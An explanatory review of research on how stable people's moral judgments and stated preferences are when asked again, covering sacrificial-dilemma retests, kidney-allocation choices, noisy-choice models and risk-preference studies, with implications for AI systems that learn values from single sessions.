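# Time-of-day, mood and fatigue effects on moral judgment and stated preferences

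## What does it mean to say that a person's preferences change from hour to hour?

People often answer the same moral or practical question differently when asked again a few hours or days later. Psychologists and economists have studied whether time of day, lack of sleep, long runs of decisions and passing moods cause these shifts, but other teams could not reproduce several of the best-known findings. Such shifts matter when someone treats one set of answers as a lasting record of a person's values, as the developers of some AI systems now do.

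In an invented example, Ruth reads about two patients at 9 a.m. on Monday. Both need a kidney, but only one is available. Patient A would gain twenty years of life from the transplant and has waited one year for it. Patient B would gain ten years and has waited seven. Ruth gives the kidney to A. At 9 p.m. on Thursday, she reads the same descriptions and gives the kidney to B.

Ruth's answer is a moral judgment, a verdict on what someone ought to do. It is also a stated preference, which is what a person says they would choose, pay or accept rather than what others see them do (her answer affects no real patient). A snapshot is everything a person expresses on one occasion, and Ruth's two snapshots disagree. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, point out that nobody criticises a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next, whereas someone who calls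 capital punishment immoral today and acceptable tomorrow, for no reason, looks inconsistent.

### Four explanations of a changed answer

Ruth may have been tired on Thursday. If tiredness regularly moves her, or people in general, toward the patient who has waited longest, then the change is a systematic shift, meaning a change in the average answer caused by a person's state or the hour of the day. Anyone who knew about this effect and that Ruth was tired could have predicted the direction of the shift.

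It may also be that nothing about Thursday evening favoured either patient. She may simply have noticed the seven years of waiting before the twenty years of life, and on another evening the choice would have gone the other way. Occasion noise is variation like this, which follows no known pattern and reflects no new reason. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, use the term more broadly, to include a doctor or judge who decides differently in the morning and in the afternoon. But if the afternoon decisions were reliably harsher, that would be a systematic shift and would call for a different remedy.

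Or perhaps Ruth spent Wednesday thinking about what seven years on a waiting list does to a person, and concluded that she had given it too little weight. That is a reasoned change, and few people would want to correct it. Social Science Space makes the same distinction with an example from Kahneman's book. A fingerprint analyst who sees only the print, and calls it a match one day and inconclusive another, is showing noise, while one who changes the verdict because of extra information is not. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest testing for this by asking the question a third time, since a change made for a reason should generally last. The test is useful but rough, because people can reconsider and return to their first answer, and a month of bad sleep can make a change last even if it was made without a reason.

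The remaining possibility is that Ruth never had a firm preference to report. The two patients seemed about equally deserving, so she just picked one. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers similar kidney questions over two weeks. They note that a person who is indifferent between two patients can choose differently each time while following a stable strategy, though the choice still matters to the patients. A near-tie also strengthens the effect of the other causes, because it takes less tiredness or stray attention to change a close decision.

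Ruth's two answers fit all four explanations. More answers help, but only up to a point. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moral Change or Noise?* that AI systems should follow "legitimate" changes in a person's moral views and ignore arbitrary ones, but they concede that even a long record of choices leaves out why the person changed.

### Comparing people with others and with themselves

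Suppose a researcher puts Ruth's question to 200 volunteers in the morning and to 200 others in the evening. In the morning group 60 per cent choose Patient A, and in the evening group 50 per cent. People may shift toward Patient B during the day, or the two groups may contain different kinds of people. Arechar, Kraft-Todd and Rand (2017), in *Turking overtime*, recruited 2,336 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and compared those who took part by day with those who took part at night. The night participants were less experienced with online studies, less conscientious and more neurotic. Their decisions about giving, punishing and waiting for money did not differ from those of the day participants, but a different mix of people could still affect the results in studies of other judgments.

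Randomly assigning volunteers to morning or evening would deal with this problem. A clear difference between the two groups' averages would then be good evidence that the hour shifts the average. It would still not show that any particular person changed, since each person answered only once. *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions* (McManus, Young and Sweetman, 2023) describes an earlier demonstration of what can go wrong when different people judge different things. One group rated how large the number 9 is, another group rated 221, and 9 came out as larger, although anyone who saw both numbers would have disagreed. Presumably the first group had small numbers in mind and the second had three-digit ones.

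A within-person design compares the same people's answers in different states or at different times. Ruth's conscientiousness, politics and general sympathy for people who have waited a long time are the same on both occasions, so they cannot explain why her answers differ. If everyone answers first in the morning and then in the evening, the researcher cannot separate the effect of the evening from the effect of seeing the question again, so half the participants should start in the evening. People may also remember their earlier answers. To make this less likely, Boerstler and colleagues swapped the patients between left and right, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names. Besides a morning and an evening answer, the researcher needs a second morning answer from the same person to see how much her answers vary when her state stays the same.

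Even in a well-designed study, the average can describe very few of the participants. McManus and colleagues reanalysed open data from ten publications in moral and social psychology, all with repeated measurements, and counted the participants whose own answers matched the published pattern. The share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent. They deliberately looked for bad cases, so the figures show how severe the problem can be but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

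A relationship found across people can be reversed within one person. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, borrow an example from typing. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they are more experienced, but any single typist who speeds up makes more. Similarly, a finding that people who sleep little are harsher judges would not establish that a particular person becomes harsher after a short night.

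### The measures

In a hypothetical example, five people rate Ruth's case from 1 (definitely Patient A) to 7 (definitely Patient B), with 4 for neither. The table gives their Monday ratings and two possible sets of Thursday ratings.

| Person | Monday | Thursday, if all move up one point | Thursday, if each moves separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sam | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Tara | 4 | 5 | 5 |
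| Umar | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Vera | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Average | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The test–retest correlation measures how well people keep their relative positions from one occasion to the next, with 1 meaning perfectly. In the middle column, everyone shifts by the same amount, which preserves their order and spacing, so the correlation is exactly 1. In the last column, the correlation is only 0.5 even though the average has not moved. So neither a high correlation nor a steady average is enough to show that people's preferences are stable.

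A low correlation also needs careful interpretation, because it can arise when people barely differ from each other and small fluctuations are enough to change how they rank. *The reliability paradox*, an analysis of laboratory tasks in psychology, describes this problem. Uniform responses make a task's average effect robust, but they also make the task poor at telling people apart.

The reversal rate, the share of repeated answers that switch from one side to the other, is easier to interpret. On a rating scale, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong count only changes that cross the midpoint. By that rule, the last column has a reversal rate of one in five, because only Umar reverses, going from 5 to 3, and the middle column has no reversals.

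For systematic shifts, researchers usually report a standardised effect size, written d or g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of an answer from the average). If tiredness moves the average rating from 4.0 to 4.3 and the standard deviation is 1.5, then d is 0.2, which psychologists by convention call small. Some within-person studies divide instead by the standard deviation of the individual changes and call the result dz. With a test–retest correlation of 0.9, the same 0.3-point shift gives a dz of about 0.45, so d and dz are not directly comparable. Even with a dz of 0.45, about a third of people move in the opposite direction to the average if the individual changes follow a bell curve.

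The average shift can be zero even when many people change their answers. For example, out of 100 rested people, 50 might choose Patient A and 50 Patient B. If 20 people in each group switch when they are tired, the split is still 50 to 50 and the measured effect of tiredness is zero, even though 40 people changed their choice. Some of them may react to tiredness in a consistent way. One person might favor the patient who has waited longest, and another the patient who would gain the most years. Only repeated answers from the same people, both rested and tired, could distinguish these consistent reactions from noise.

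When a study detects no shift in preferences, there may be none, or the study may have been too small to detect it. A Bayes factor helps to distinguish these possibilities by comparing how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Suppose 20 people reverse their choice between a rested and a tired session. One hypothesis is that reversals are equally likely to go either way, and the other is that three quarters of them go toward Patient B. If 10 of the 20 go toward B, the data are about 18 times more probable under the first hypothesis, which is fairly strong evidence against a shift of that size. If 15 go toward B, the data favour the shift by about 14 to 1. If 12 do, the data favour no shift by only about 2 to 1, which settles very little. The Bayes factor also depends on the size of the hypothesised shift, and with 20 people it would be far harder to rule out a shift in which only 55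 per cent of reversals go toward B.

Preregistration means that researchers publish their hypothesis, sample size and planned analysis before they collect the data. It matters a great deal here because "tired" and "evening" can be defined in many ways. A researcher who tries three definitions of evening, two outcomes and two rules for excluding careless participants has twelve analyses to choose from. If there were no real effect and the twelve were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold is 46 per cent. Readers can also check whether a study departed from its public plan. For one survey, McManus and colleagues registered a target of 280 researchers, got 256 responses and reported the shortfall.

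### A model of noisy choice

Psychologists and economists often describe answers like Ruth's with a logistic choice model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)/s))

Here uA and uB are how strongly Ruth favours each patient, all things considered, and s is the amount of noise in her choices. When uA and uB are equal, the probability is one half. As the gap between them grows, the probability that she chooses the patient she favours more rises toward 1. Boerstler and colleagues and Keswani and colleagues both use a version of this, the Bradley–Terry model, in which each patient's score is a weighted sum of features such as years gained and years waited. Keswani and colleagues measure the difficulty of a question by how close the two scores are.

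If p is the probability of choosing A and the two occasions are independent, the two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). In the next table, the gap between the patients stays at 1 and only the noise changes.

| Noise (s) | Chance of choosing A | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 21% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 62% | 47% |

Ruth's values, including her margin in favour of Patient A, are the same in every row, but her reversal rate rises from almost zero to almost 50 per cent. A near-tie has much the same effect. If the margin is only 0.1, she gives two different answers 48 per cent of the time even at s = 0.25, the steadiest setting in the table.

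In the model, a systematic shift changes the gap. If s is 0.5 and tiredness cuts Ruth's margin for Patient A from 1 to 0.5, her chance of choosing A falls from 88 per cent to 73 per cent. A rested answer will then differ from a tired one 32 per cent of the time. Two rested answers would differ 21 per cent of the time, so about two thirds of the disagreement would occur without tiredness.

In the model, only the ratio of the gap to the noise affects the choices, so a strong preference with a lot of noise produces the same pattern of answers as a weak preference with little noise. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) make the more general point in *Time Will Tell* that nobody can infer preferences from noisy choices without making assumptions about how the noise is distributed. They propose also recording how long people take to answer. If the response times meet a certain condition, the choices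 reveal preferences without those assumptions.

### Learning from one sitting

This matters for AI systems that learn a person's values from a single session of questions, which Keswani and colleagues describe as the standard approach to building morally aligned AI. The developer collects Ruth's answers and fits a preference model, a statistical model that predicts her further choices. A longer questionnaire reduces noise, because stray answers about different pairs of patients tend to cancel out, but it does much less to correct a systematic shift. If Ruth is tired on Thursday evening, she is tired for all sixty questions, and the fitted model will include the effects of her tiredness as if they were part of her values.

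## How often do people reverse a moral judgment when asked again?

In the most direct test so far, people reversed about one in seven of their moral judgments when asked again about a week later. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave volunteers six sacrificial dilemmas, short stories in which a character can save five people by causing the death of one. The volunteers rated whether the character should do it, from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 for neither. They rated the same stories again 6–8 days later, and a third time after another 6–8 days.

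Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recruited 461 people in Britain and the United States through Prolific, an online pool of paid research participants. Each round included an attention check written like another dilemma, which ended by telling people which answer to pick. Some people missed that instruction and others did not return, which left 288 for comparing the first two rounds and 241 for comparing the second and third. The table shows the changes between the first two rounds.

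| Dilemma | The act in question | Test–retest correlation | Ratings that changed | Reversals | Average size of a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | Make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and toward one | 0.62 | 55% | 16% | 3.43 points |
| Gas | Divert poison gas from a room with five workers to a room with one | 0.55 | 56% | 20% | 3.39 |
| Footbridge | Push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway railroad car | 0.72 | 48% | 10% | 3.40 |
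| Transplant | Kill a patient during surgery and use the organs for five others | 0.61 | 30% | 8% | 4.55 |
| Expedition | Cut a fellow hostage's throat so that the rest can escape | 0.66 | 55% | 16% | 3.22 |
| Baby | Smother a crying baby so that soldiers do not find the group | 0.74 | 51% | 12% | 3.35 |
| All six | | 0.66 | 49% | 14% | 3.56 |

About half of all ratings changed, by nearly two points on average. Fourteen per cent crossed the midpoint, another 11 per cent moved onto or off it, and the rest of the changes only made a judgment stronger or weaker. Most reversals were larger than the two-point minimum (from 3 to 5 or back). They averaged 3.56 points, roughly the distance from "probably should" to "almost certainly should not".

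Transplant had the fewest reversals but a below-average correlation. Presumably most people firmly oppose killing the patient, and when answers vary so little, a few people who move from one end of the scale to the other can lower the correlation considerably. People reversed their judgments about Transplant less often than about Footbridge, though from the correlations alone they would seem less settled about Transplant.

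The reversals were also spread across many participants. Fifty-four per cent reversed at least one of their six judgments, and about 5 per cent reversed three or more. If everyone had been equally prone to reverse, and each reversal independent of the others, those figures would have been about 59 per cent and 4 per cent. So a small group of erratic people can't be responsible for most of the reversals.

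### Did people change their minds for reasons?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for reasoned changes in three ways, and found little sign of them in any.

A third round of ratings tested whether the changes lasted. People who had changed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely to change it again. The odds of a reversal (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were about five times as high for people who had already reversed. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), a master's thesis on the same data, reports 7.6 times. The published paper concludes that the changes "did not generally persist".

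The odds don't support a conclusion that strong. Suppose p is the chance that a person says the character should act, and each answer is independent. The chance of reversing between the first two rounds is then 2p(1 − p), as in Ruth's case. The chance of reversing twice in a row, by answering yes-no-yes or no-yes-no, is p(1 − p). So if the answers were pure noise, half of all reversals would be followed by a second one, whatever the value of p. With an overall reversal rate of 14 per cent, only about 8 per cent of the judgments that had not reversed the first time would reverse the second time. The odds of reversing the second time would therefore be about 11 times as high for judgments that had reversed the first time as for those that had not.

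The observed factor of 5 to 7.6 is well short of that. Based on the published rates, an estimated 32 to 39 per cent of the reversed judgments reversed again in the third round. This estimate is rough because the researchers' statistical model also adjusts for differences between people and between dilemmas. But it suggests that most reversals still held a week later, even though noise probably produced the majority of them.

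Another analysis in the thesis supports the same conclusion. Rehren compared the size and direction of each person's two changes and found that the later change tended to cancel part of the earlier one, with a slope of −0.39. If every rating were a fixed opinion plus new random noise each time, the slope would be −0.5, because an unusually high second rating raises the first change and lowers the next by the same amount. If all changes lasted, the slope would be zero. We would expect a slope of −0.39 if a little under four fifths of the variation in the changes was temporary. The rest could come from people changing their minds for reasons, but a bad month would produce the same pattern.

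People who change once may be more likely to change again for other reasons. Those who are torn over a particular dilemma will keep crossing the midpoint, while those with firm views never will. Such near-ties may well account for many of the reversals, but that wouldn't mean the other changes happened without a reason.

Careless answering would have the same effect, and Rehren mentions it as a possible explanation despite the decoy questions. But someone who picks one of the seven points at random both times lands on opposite sides of the midpoint only 37 per cent of the time, so 38 per cent of the sample would have to answer at random to produce all the reversals. Random answers should also reverse equally often on every dilemma. Only 8 per cent of judgments reversed on Transplant, so random answering can explain at most 8 percentage points of the 20 per cent reversal rate on Gas, and probably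 explains far fewer.

The researchers also tested whether reflective people changed their judgments more. In the third round, participants filled in short scales of open-minded thinking and enjoyment of mental effort, and tried seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Open-mindedness did not predict reversals. People who enjoy mental effort reversed slightly more often, but the scale measuring this was unreliable. People who did well on the puzzles reversed slightly less often. It is also unclear what the reasons hypothesis predicts here, because a reflective person may be readier to reconsider but may also have thought harder the first time and so have less to reconsider.

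Finally, the researchers asked participants whether they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them outside the study. Nearly half had, and 16 per cent said they had changed their mind about at least one as a result. This group accounted for 17 per cent of the changed ratings between the first two rounds and 19 per cent of the reversals, so its members changed their answers about as often as everyone else. People are often wrong about why they judge as they do, so this doesn't prove much about their reasons. It does suggest that asking people whether they have changed their mind is a poor way to find out whose answers have changed.

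Growing confidence does not explain the changes either. If people had become surer of their views, their second ratings should have been more extreme, but only 45 per cent of the changes that stayed on one side of the midpoint moved toward the extreme. Rehren concedes in the thesis that tests like these could have supported the reasons hypothesis but cannot rule it out. A better experiment would give some participants arguments against their own judgments between rounds and measure how much more their ratings change than those of the other participants.

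### The same correlation in other studies

An earlier study, *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (Helzer et al., 2017), asked adults to answer yes or no to five sacrificial dilemmas, and repeated the dilemmas with some of them at least eight days later. It also found a correlation of 0.66, but Helzer and colleagues took this as evidence that people's moral judgments are highly consistent.

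The two figures measure different things. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated the ratings for each dilemma and then averaged the six results. Helzer and colleagues gave each person an overall score across the five dilemmas and correlated those scores. Combining answers hides changes that offset each other. Someone who approves of the sacrifice only in the Shark and Gas stories one week, and only in the Footbridge and Baby stories the next, gets the same score both times despite reversing four judgments. Because some of the noise in single answers should cancel out in an overall score, a correlation of 0.66 between overall scores is less impressive than the same correlation between single answers.

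Still, Helzer and colleagues have evidence that differences between people seem to last. In two further studies, with 130 and 327 people, they collected 32 judgments from each person in eight contexts known to affect answers. People who were more willing than others to sacrifice one person for the greater number in one context were generally more willing in the others too. So a person's answers can show roughly where they stand compared with other people, but still give little idea of what they would say about a particular case next week.

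Group averages can be even steadier than individual judgments. *Moral Decision-Making During COVID-19* tested the hypothesis that public messages about saving lives would make people more willing to sacrifice one person for several. The share of answers favoring the sacrifice was the same in April and September 2020 as before the pandemic, although individuals varied.

Answers to sacrificial dilemmas may be unusually unstable because the dilemmas set two strong moral concerns against each other. In the thesis, Rehren checked this by collecting results for two questionnaires that ask people how far they agree with short moral statements. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. One of its statements is that it is wrong that rich children inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. The Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire covers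 seven areas, including family, property and returning favours. The table also includes a result from *Moral expansiveness short form*, a study of a questionnaire about how widely people extend their moral concern.

| Questionnaire | People | Time between rounds | Test–retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations | 123 students | about 5 weeks | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| Moral Foundations | 137 adults | 1 month | 0.46 to 0.75 |
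| Moral Foundations | 127 people | 2.5 years | 0.68 to 0.73 |
| Moral Foundations | the same 127 people | 1 year | 0.73 to 0.83 |
| Morality-as-Cooperation | 137 adults | 1 month | 0.66 to 0.87 |
| Moral expansiveness, short form | 307 people | 5 weeks | 0.61 |

The ranges cover the different parts of each questionnaire. Psychologists who design tests often treat 0.7 as adequate, but that is only a convention. The dilemmas, at 0.66, are toward the lower end of the table but not unusually low. The comparison is loose because the studies used different scales and different kinds of people.

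Rehren also counted reversals in the data on the 127 people. Depending on the moral area, 13 to 20 per cent of answers switched between agreement and disagreement over 2.5 years, and 10 to 15 per cent over the following year. Those rates are close to the 14 per cent found for the dilemmas after a single week. If reversals came mainly from gradual changes in people's moral views, they should be far more common after years than after days. The similar rates suggest that much of the instability appears within a week, though only a study that asked the same questions at both intervals could confirm this.

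### Who should get the kidney?

With only two or three rounds, it is hard to tell someone who is always undecided from someone who changed their mind once. Boerstler and colleagues held ten sessions over two weeks. In each, participants saw 60 pairs of patients and chose which patient should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and in the second of two studies they appeared twice per session. The researchers picked three of the six to have an obvious answer and three to divide opinion.

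In the first study, the patients differed in the decades of life they stood to gain, their number of children, their past drinking and their criminal record. In the second, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. The samples were small, because Boerstler and colleagues analysed only people who answered at least 300 of the 600 questions. That left 19 of the 30 recruits in the first study and 52 of the 82 in the second. People who answer that many questions are probably more patient than average, and perhaps more consistent.

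For each repeated pair, the researchers calculated how often each person chose the patient they picked more often overall. They call this measure stability, and it can't fall below 50 per cent. Stability was at least 99 per cent in both studies on the pairs with an obvious answer. On the three difficult pairs in the second study, it was 86, 86 and 88 per cent. In the first study, it was 95, 94 and 90 per cent on the pairs meant to be difficult, but only the last pair really divided the participants. Boerstler and colleagues summarise the instability on controversial pairs as 10 to 18 per cent, a slightly wider range than these figures imply. Keswani and colleagues later found instability of 6 to 20 per cent with similar questions.

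These percentages measure how often a person gives their most frequent answer, which is different from how often two of their answers disagree. A person who chooses Patient A in eight sessions out of ten is 80 per cent stable, but two of that person's answers picked at random will differ about a third of the time. The distribution of scores in the second study suggests that two answers from the same person to a difficult pair would differ roughly 20 per cent of the time, about the same as for the Gas dilemma.

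Some people were much more consistent than others. On each difficult pair, 15 to 23 of the 52 participants made the same choice every time, while three or four split their choices about evenly. Only five participants were fully consistent on all six pairs.

Two of the three explanations Boerstler and colleagues considered fit the data poorly. One was haste, but people took longer when they went against their usual choice. On one difficult pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. The other was that people lose track when patients differ in many ways at once, but one of the obvious pairs differed on all five features, just like the difficult pairs, and people's choices on it were 99 per cent stable.

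The third, which has the most support, was that people waver when the choice is close. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate each person's weights and score the two patients. On the difficult pairs, answers were more stable when the scores were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. Slow answers fit this too, since close calls take longer. However, the argument is partly circular. The repeated pairs were among the choices used to estimate the weights, so a person who split evenly on a pair would tend to get similar scores for the two patients. Boerstler and colleagues also note that they have no causal evidence. They could get some by building new pairs for each participant, some predicted to be close and some not, and testing whether answers to the close ones change more often.

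### Could it be measurement error?

People's judgments may stay the same while only their recorded answers change, an objection Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong take seriously. A participant who thinks the same thing both weeks may still misread a sentence, press the wrong button, or rate the same opinion a 5 the first time and a 6 the second. Researchers call the gap between a recorded answer and the true one measurement error, and a test–retest correlation can't distinguish it from a real change of judgment.

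The objection is strong against the finding that half of all ratings changed, because many of those changes were small and moral opinions aren't precise enough to separate a 5 from a 6. It is weaker against reversals that average three and a half points on a seven-point scale.

Slips explain even less of the kidney results. When the answer was obvious, the same people in the same sessions chose the same patient at least 99 per cent of the time. A random click would pick the wrong patient half the time, so no more than about 2 per cent of the answers can have been random. That would account for about one percentage point of the 12 to 14 points of instability on the difficult pairs. In the second study, participants were also asked to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. Response times were longer on the difficult pairs, which suggests that people were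 not paying less attention to them.

It is harder to answer the objection that people might make firmer judgments if their answers affected who got a kidney or who died. Boerstler and colleagues accept that doctors or kidney patients might answer differently. Only studies of real decisions could show whether higher stakes make judgments firmer, and people rarely face the same real decision twice.

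For some purposes, though, it doesn't matter whether the judgment or the measurement is unstable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong think instability on this scale should worry moral philosophers, and they point out that some psychologists use a single dilemma to classify people as utilitarian or not. About one in seven would be classified differently a week later. Anyone who trains an AI system on a single round of answers faces the same problem.

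Both versions of the objection also assume that there is a true judgment to get wrong. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on the human ratings used to train AI models, questions this. It defines a person's consistency over time as the share of repeated questions that they answer the same way. When someone choosing between two options scores about 0.5, the score expected from random answers, the paper treats the answers as probable "non-attitudes", meaning that the person has no real opinion on the matter. Most people in the dilemma and kidney studies were far more consistent than that. The three or four who split evenly on a difficult pair of patients may have had no real opinion, but someone who was indifferent between the two patients would also score about 0.5.

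In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, each pair appeared twice in a session, which could help to separate passing states from moment-to-moment noise. One could check whether a person's answers agree more often within a day than across days. If they do, that would suggest something about the day affects their answers, though people may also remember what they chose half an hour earlier. The published stability figures combine same-day and different-day repetitions.

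None of these studies varied people's mood, tiredness or hour of answering, so they measure total instability but don't show how much of it comes from any of those causes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong list tiredness, alcohol and a smelly trash can near the computer as possible causes they did not test, and suggest that future studies record such things in each round. Some of their volunteers presumably answered after a poor night's sleep or late in the evening, so the 14 per cent already includes any effect of everyday tiredness on answers about these dilemmas. A whole night without sleep could have a larger effect, but few of the volunteers are likely to have answered just after one.

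## How stable are stated preferences about money, risk and public goods?

People are at least as inconsistent about money as about morality, even when they are asked the same question again within minutes. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, had 80 students in Los Angeles choose between pairs of gambles for real money. Two answers from the same student to the same hard pair differed about 30 per cent of the time.

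Researchers have faced this question since they first tried to measure what money is worth to people. In *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, Moscati describes an experiment that the statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychology student Philip Nogee ran at Harvard in 1949. They showed students and National Guardsmen a poker hand and offered each a bet. Anyone who accepted rolled five dice and won a stated sum if the roll beat the hand, or lost 5 cents if it didn't. The testing lasted about four months, according to Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955) in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*.

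Economic theory at the time assumed that a person who preferred a bet once would always prefer it. Mosteller and Nogee's volunteers sometimes took a bet and sometimes refused the same one, so the two researchers made use of the inconsistency. They counted people as indifferent to a bet if they accepted it half the time. If p is the chance of losing and x is the prize, indifference means that

u(0) = p · u(−5¢) + (1 − p) · u(x)

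where u is the value a person puts on an outcome. Setting u(0) to 0 and u(−5¢) to −1 gives u(x) = p/(1 − p). So if someone with a one-in-three chance of winning accepts half the time when the prize is 12 cents, winning 12 cents is worth twice as much to that person as losing 5 cents hurts. By definition, two answers to that bet will differ half the time, even though the person's values haven't changed. One Harvard student was so erratic that Mosteller and Nogee could not find any such values.

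Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked people to make the same 100 choices between two options on two occasions and used the answers to compare rival theories of choice under risk.

### Varying an answer on purpose

In one of Agranov and Ortoleva's hard pairs, students chose between a gamble with an even chance of paying $0.50 or $4.50 and a safer one that paid between $1.60 and $2.80. The riskier gamble paid about 28 cents more on average. In the first part of the experiment, each pair came up three times, with other pairs in between, and nobody told the students to expect repeats. In a later part, they saw each pair three times in a row and knew this in advance. The computer picked a single round from the whole experiment to pay out, so students could not spread their risk by collecting on several choices.

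Agranov and Ortoleva report how many students gave different answers across the three repetitions. If three answers to a two-way choice aren't all the same, two of the three pairs of answers differ, so the reversal rate is exactly two thirds of the share of students who changed their answers. The table also includes three short experiments in which other students answered a single question three times in a row.

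| Choice | Repetitions | Students who varied | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six easy pairs of gambles | spread out | 0–6% | 0–4% |
| Four hard pairs | spread out | 39–51% | 26–34% |
| The same four hard pairs | in a row | 33–48% | 22–32% |
| One hard pair with prizes ten times larger | in a row | 50% | 33% |
| $12 today and $10 in two weeks, or $3 today and $22 in two weeks | in a row | 34% | 23% |
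| $13 each for oneself and two others, or $17 for oneself, $27 for one and $1 for the other | in a row | 42% | 28% |

The changes in students' answers when a question was repeated in a row are hard to explain as noise. On the second and third repetitions of a hard pair, students typically answered in about two seconds, roughly the time it took to move the mouse, so they were probably not reconsidering the choice. When the researchers asked afterwards why they had varied their answers, 41 of 52 students said they had done it deliberately, usually to hedge or diversify. Six said they had changed their minds, one was indifferent, and none called it a mistake. In a separate test, 29 per cent of the students paid 5 cents at least once to let a simulated coin choose between the gambles.

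Agranov and Ortoleva explain this with a model of people who are unsure how cautious to be. Such a person considers several attitudes to risk and judges each gamble by the one under which it is worth least. One gamble may look bad under a cautious attitude and the other under a bold one. A mixture of the two may be tolerable under both, and so better than either gamble alone.

The researchers conclude that deliberate variation is the main source of inconsistency in their data. This is convincing for the repeats in a row, although telling students that a question will come up three times may suggest to some that they should vary their answers. It is less convincing for the spread-out repeats, which are closer to answering a survey twice. On the hard pairs, students who varied their answers when the repeats came in a row were only 14 percentage points more likely than other students to have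 varied them when the repeats were spread out (about 54 per cent against 40). They also spent longer on the spread-out repeats, typically six or seven seconds. The researchers accept that preferences which change from one moment to the next would also fit the data.

Still, this suggests another possible explanation for Ruth's two answers about the kidney. She may think both patients deserve some chance and choose each of them some of the time. The difference between her answers would then be neither noise nor a change of mind, and anyone who kept only her first answer would misunderstand her view.

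The experiment also suggests that near-ties are only part of the reason people waver. One of the easy pairs offered 85 cents for certain or an even chance of 85 or 90 cents. The options were worth almost the same, but only 6 per cent of students varied their choice, because the second option could never turn out worse. By contrast, 39 per cent varied their choice on a hard pair whose average payouts differed by 36 cents. In all the hard pairs, each option was better in some way. The model of noisy choice used for Ruth has the same amount of noise for every question, but people's choices may well be noisier when they involve a real trade-off.

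Higher stakes did not make people more consistent. In the experiment with larger prizes, half of the 26 students varied their answer even though they could win up to $45. Agranov and Ortoleva also cite work by Dwenger and colleagues on university admissions in Germany, where applicants submit several rankings at the same time but only one counts. Many submitted contradictory rankings, even when they had nothing to gain by it.

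### From minutes to days

If passing states matter much, people's answers should agree more often within a day than across days. The kidney studies left open whether they do. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) made that comparison with gambles in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*.

In their first experiment, 155 people chose between 47 pairs of gambles four times in one session. Two answers to the same pair differed 19.3 per cent of the time. In the second, 28 people made each of 72 choices twelve times over three days in the same week, and answers differed 24.0 per cent of the time. The two experiments used different gambles, so the longer period may not explain the higher rate.

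Two answers agreed less often when more rounds of questions separated them. After Spicer and colleagues accounted for this, whether the answers came from the same day made no difference. The data were more than 100 times as probable under no difference as under the alternative they tested. In Ruth's invented case, tiredness raised the chance of two different answers from 21 to 32 per cent. The researchers would probably have noticed an effect that strong if it had occurred in many participants on one of their three days.

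This is some of the best evidence so far that most inconsistency arises from moment to moment. But it comes from only 28 people, who may have attended at similar hours after ordinary nights of sleep. Answers from different days were also usually more rounds apart, so the effect of time between days is hard to separate from the effect of more rounds. The study tested whether individuals were less consistent across days, so the result doesn't rule out a small average shift toward caution or risk.

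### Questionnaires and paid tasks

Researchers usually measure the stability of risk preference over months and years with a correlation instead of a reversal rate. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 579,114 people and 358 measures of risk preference. Some measures were questions about attitudes, such as general willingness to take risks, and others were questions about how often people did risky things, such as smoking or drinking. The rest were tasks, often paid, in which people chose between gambles or pumped up a simulated balloon that might burst.

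They estimated the reliability of each kind of measure, which is the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. The test–retest correlation can't be higher than the reliability, and it falls as people change over the years.

| Measure | Average reliability | Lowest and highest by topic |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about attitudes | 0.61 | 0.52 (work) to 0.66 (recreation) |
| Questions about frequency | 0.60 | 0.18 (ethical behaviour) to 0.91 (smoking) |
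| Choice tasks | 0.25 | 0.21 (insurance) to 0.33 (investment) |

The tasks did surprisingly badly. Even questionnaires about people's feelings, which one would expect to change from day to day, were considerably more reliable.

Bagaïni and colleagues suggest several reasons why questions about risk attitudes are more reliable than tasks. When people say how willing they are to take risks, they can draw on years of memories, whereas a task records a few choices made in one sitting. A task may also measure how well someone handles probabilities, and its tight rules may hide personal differences. If errors are independent across sittings, the standard formula for combining measurements implies that averaging five sittings of a task would raise its reliability from 0.25 to about 0.63, which is as high as the reliability of the attitude questions.

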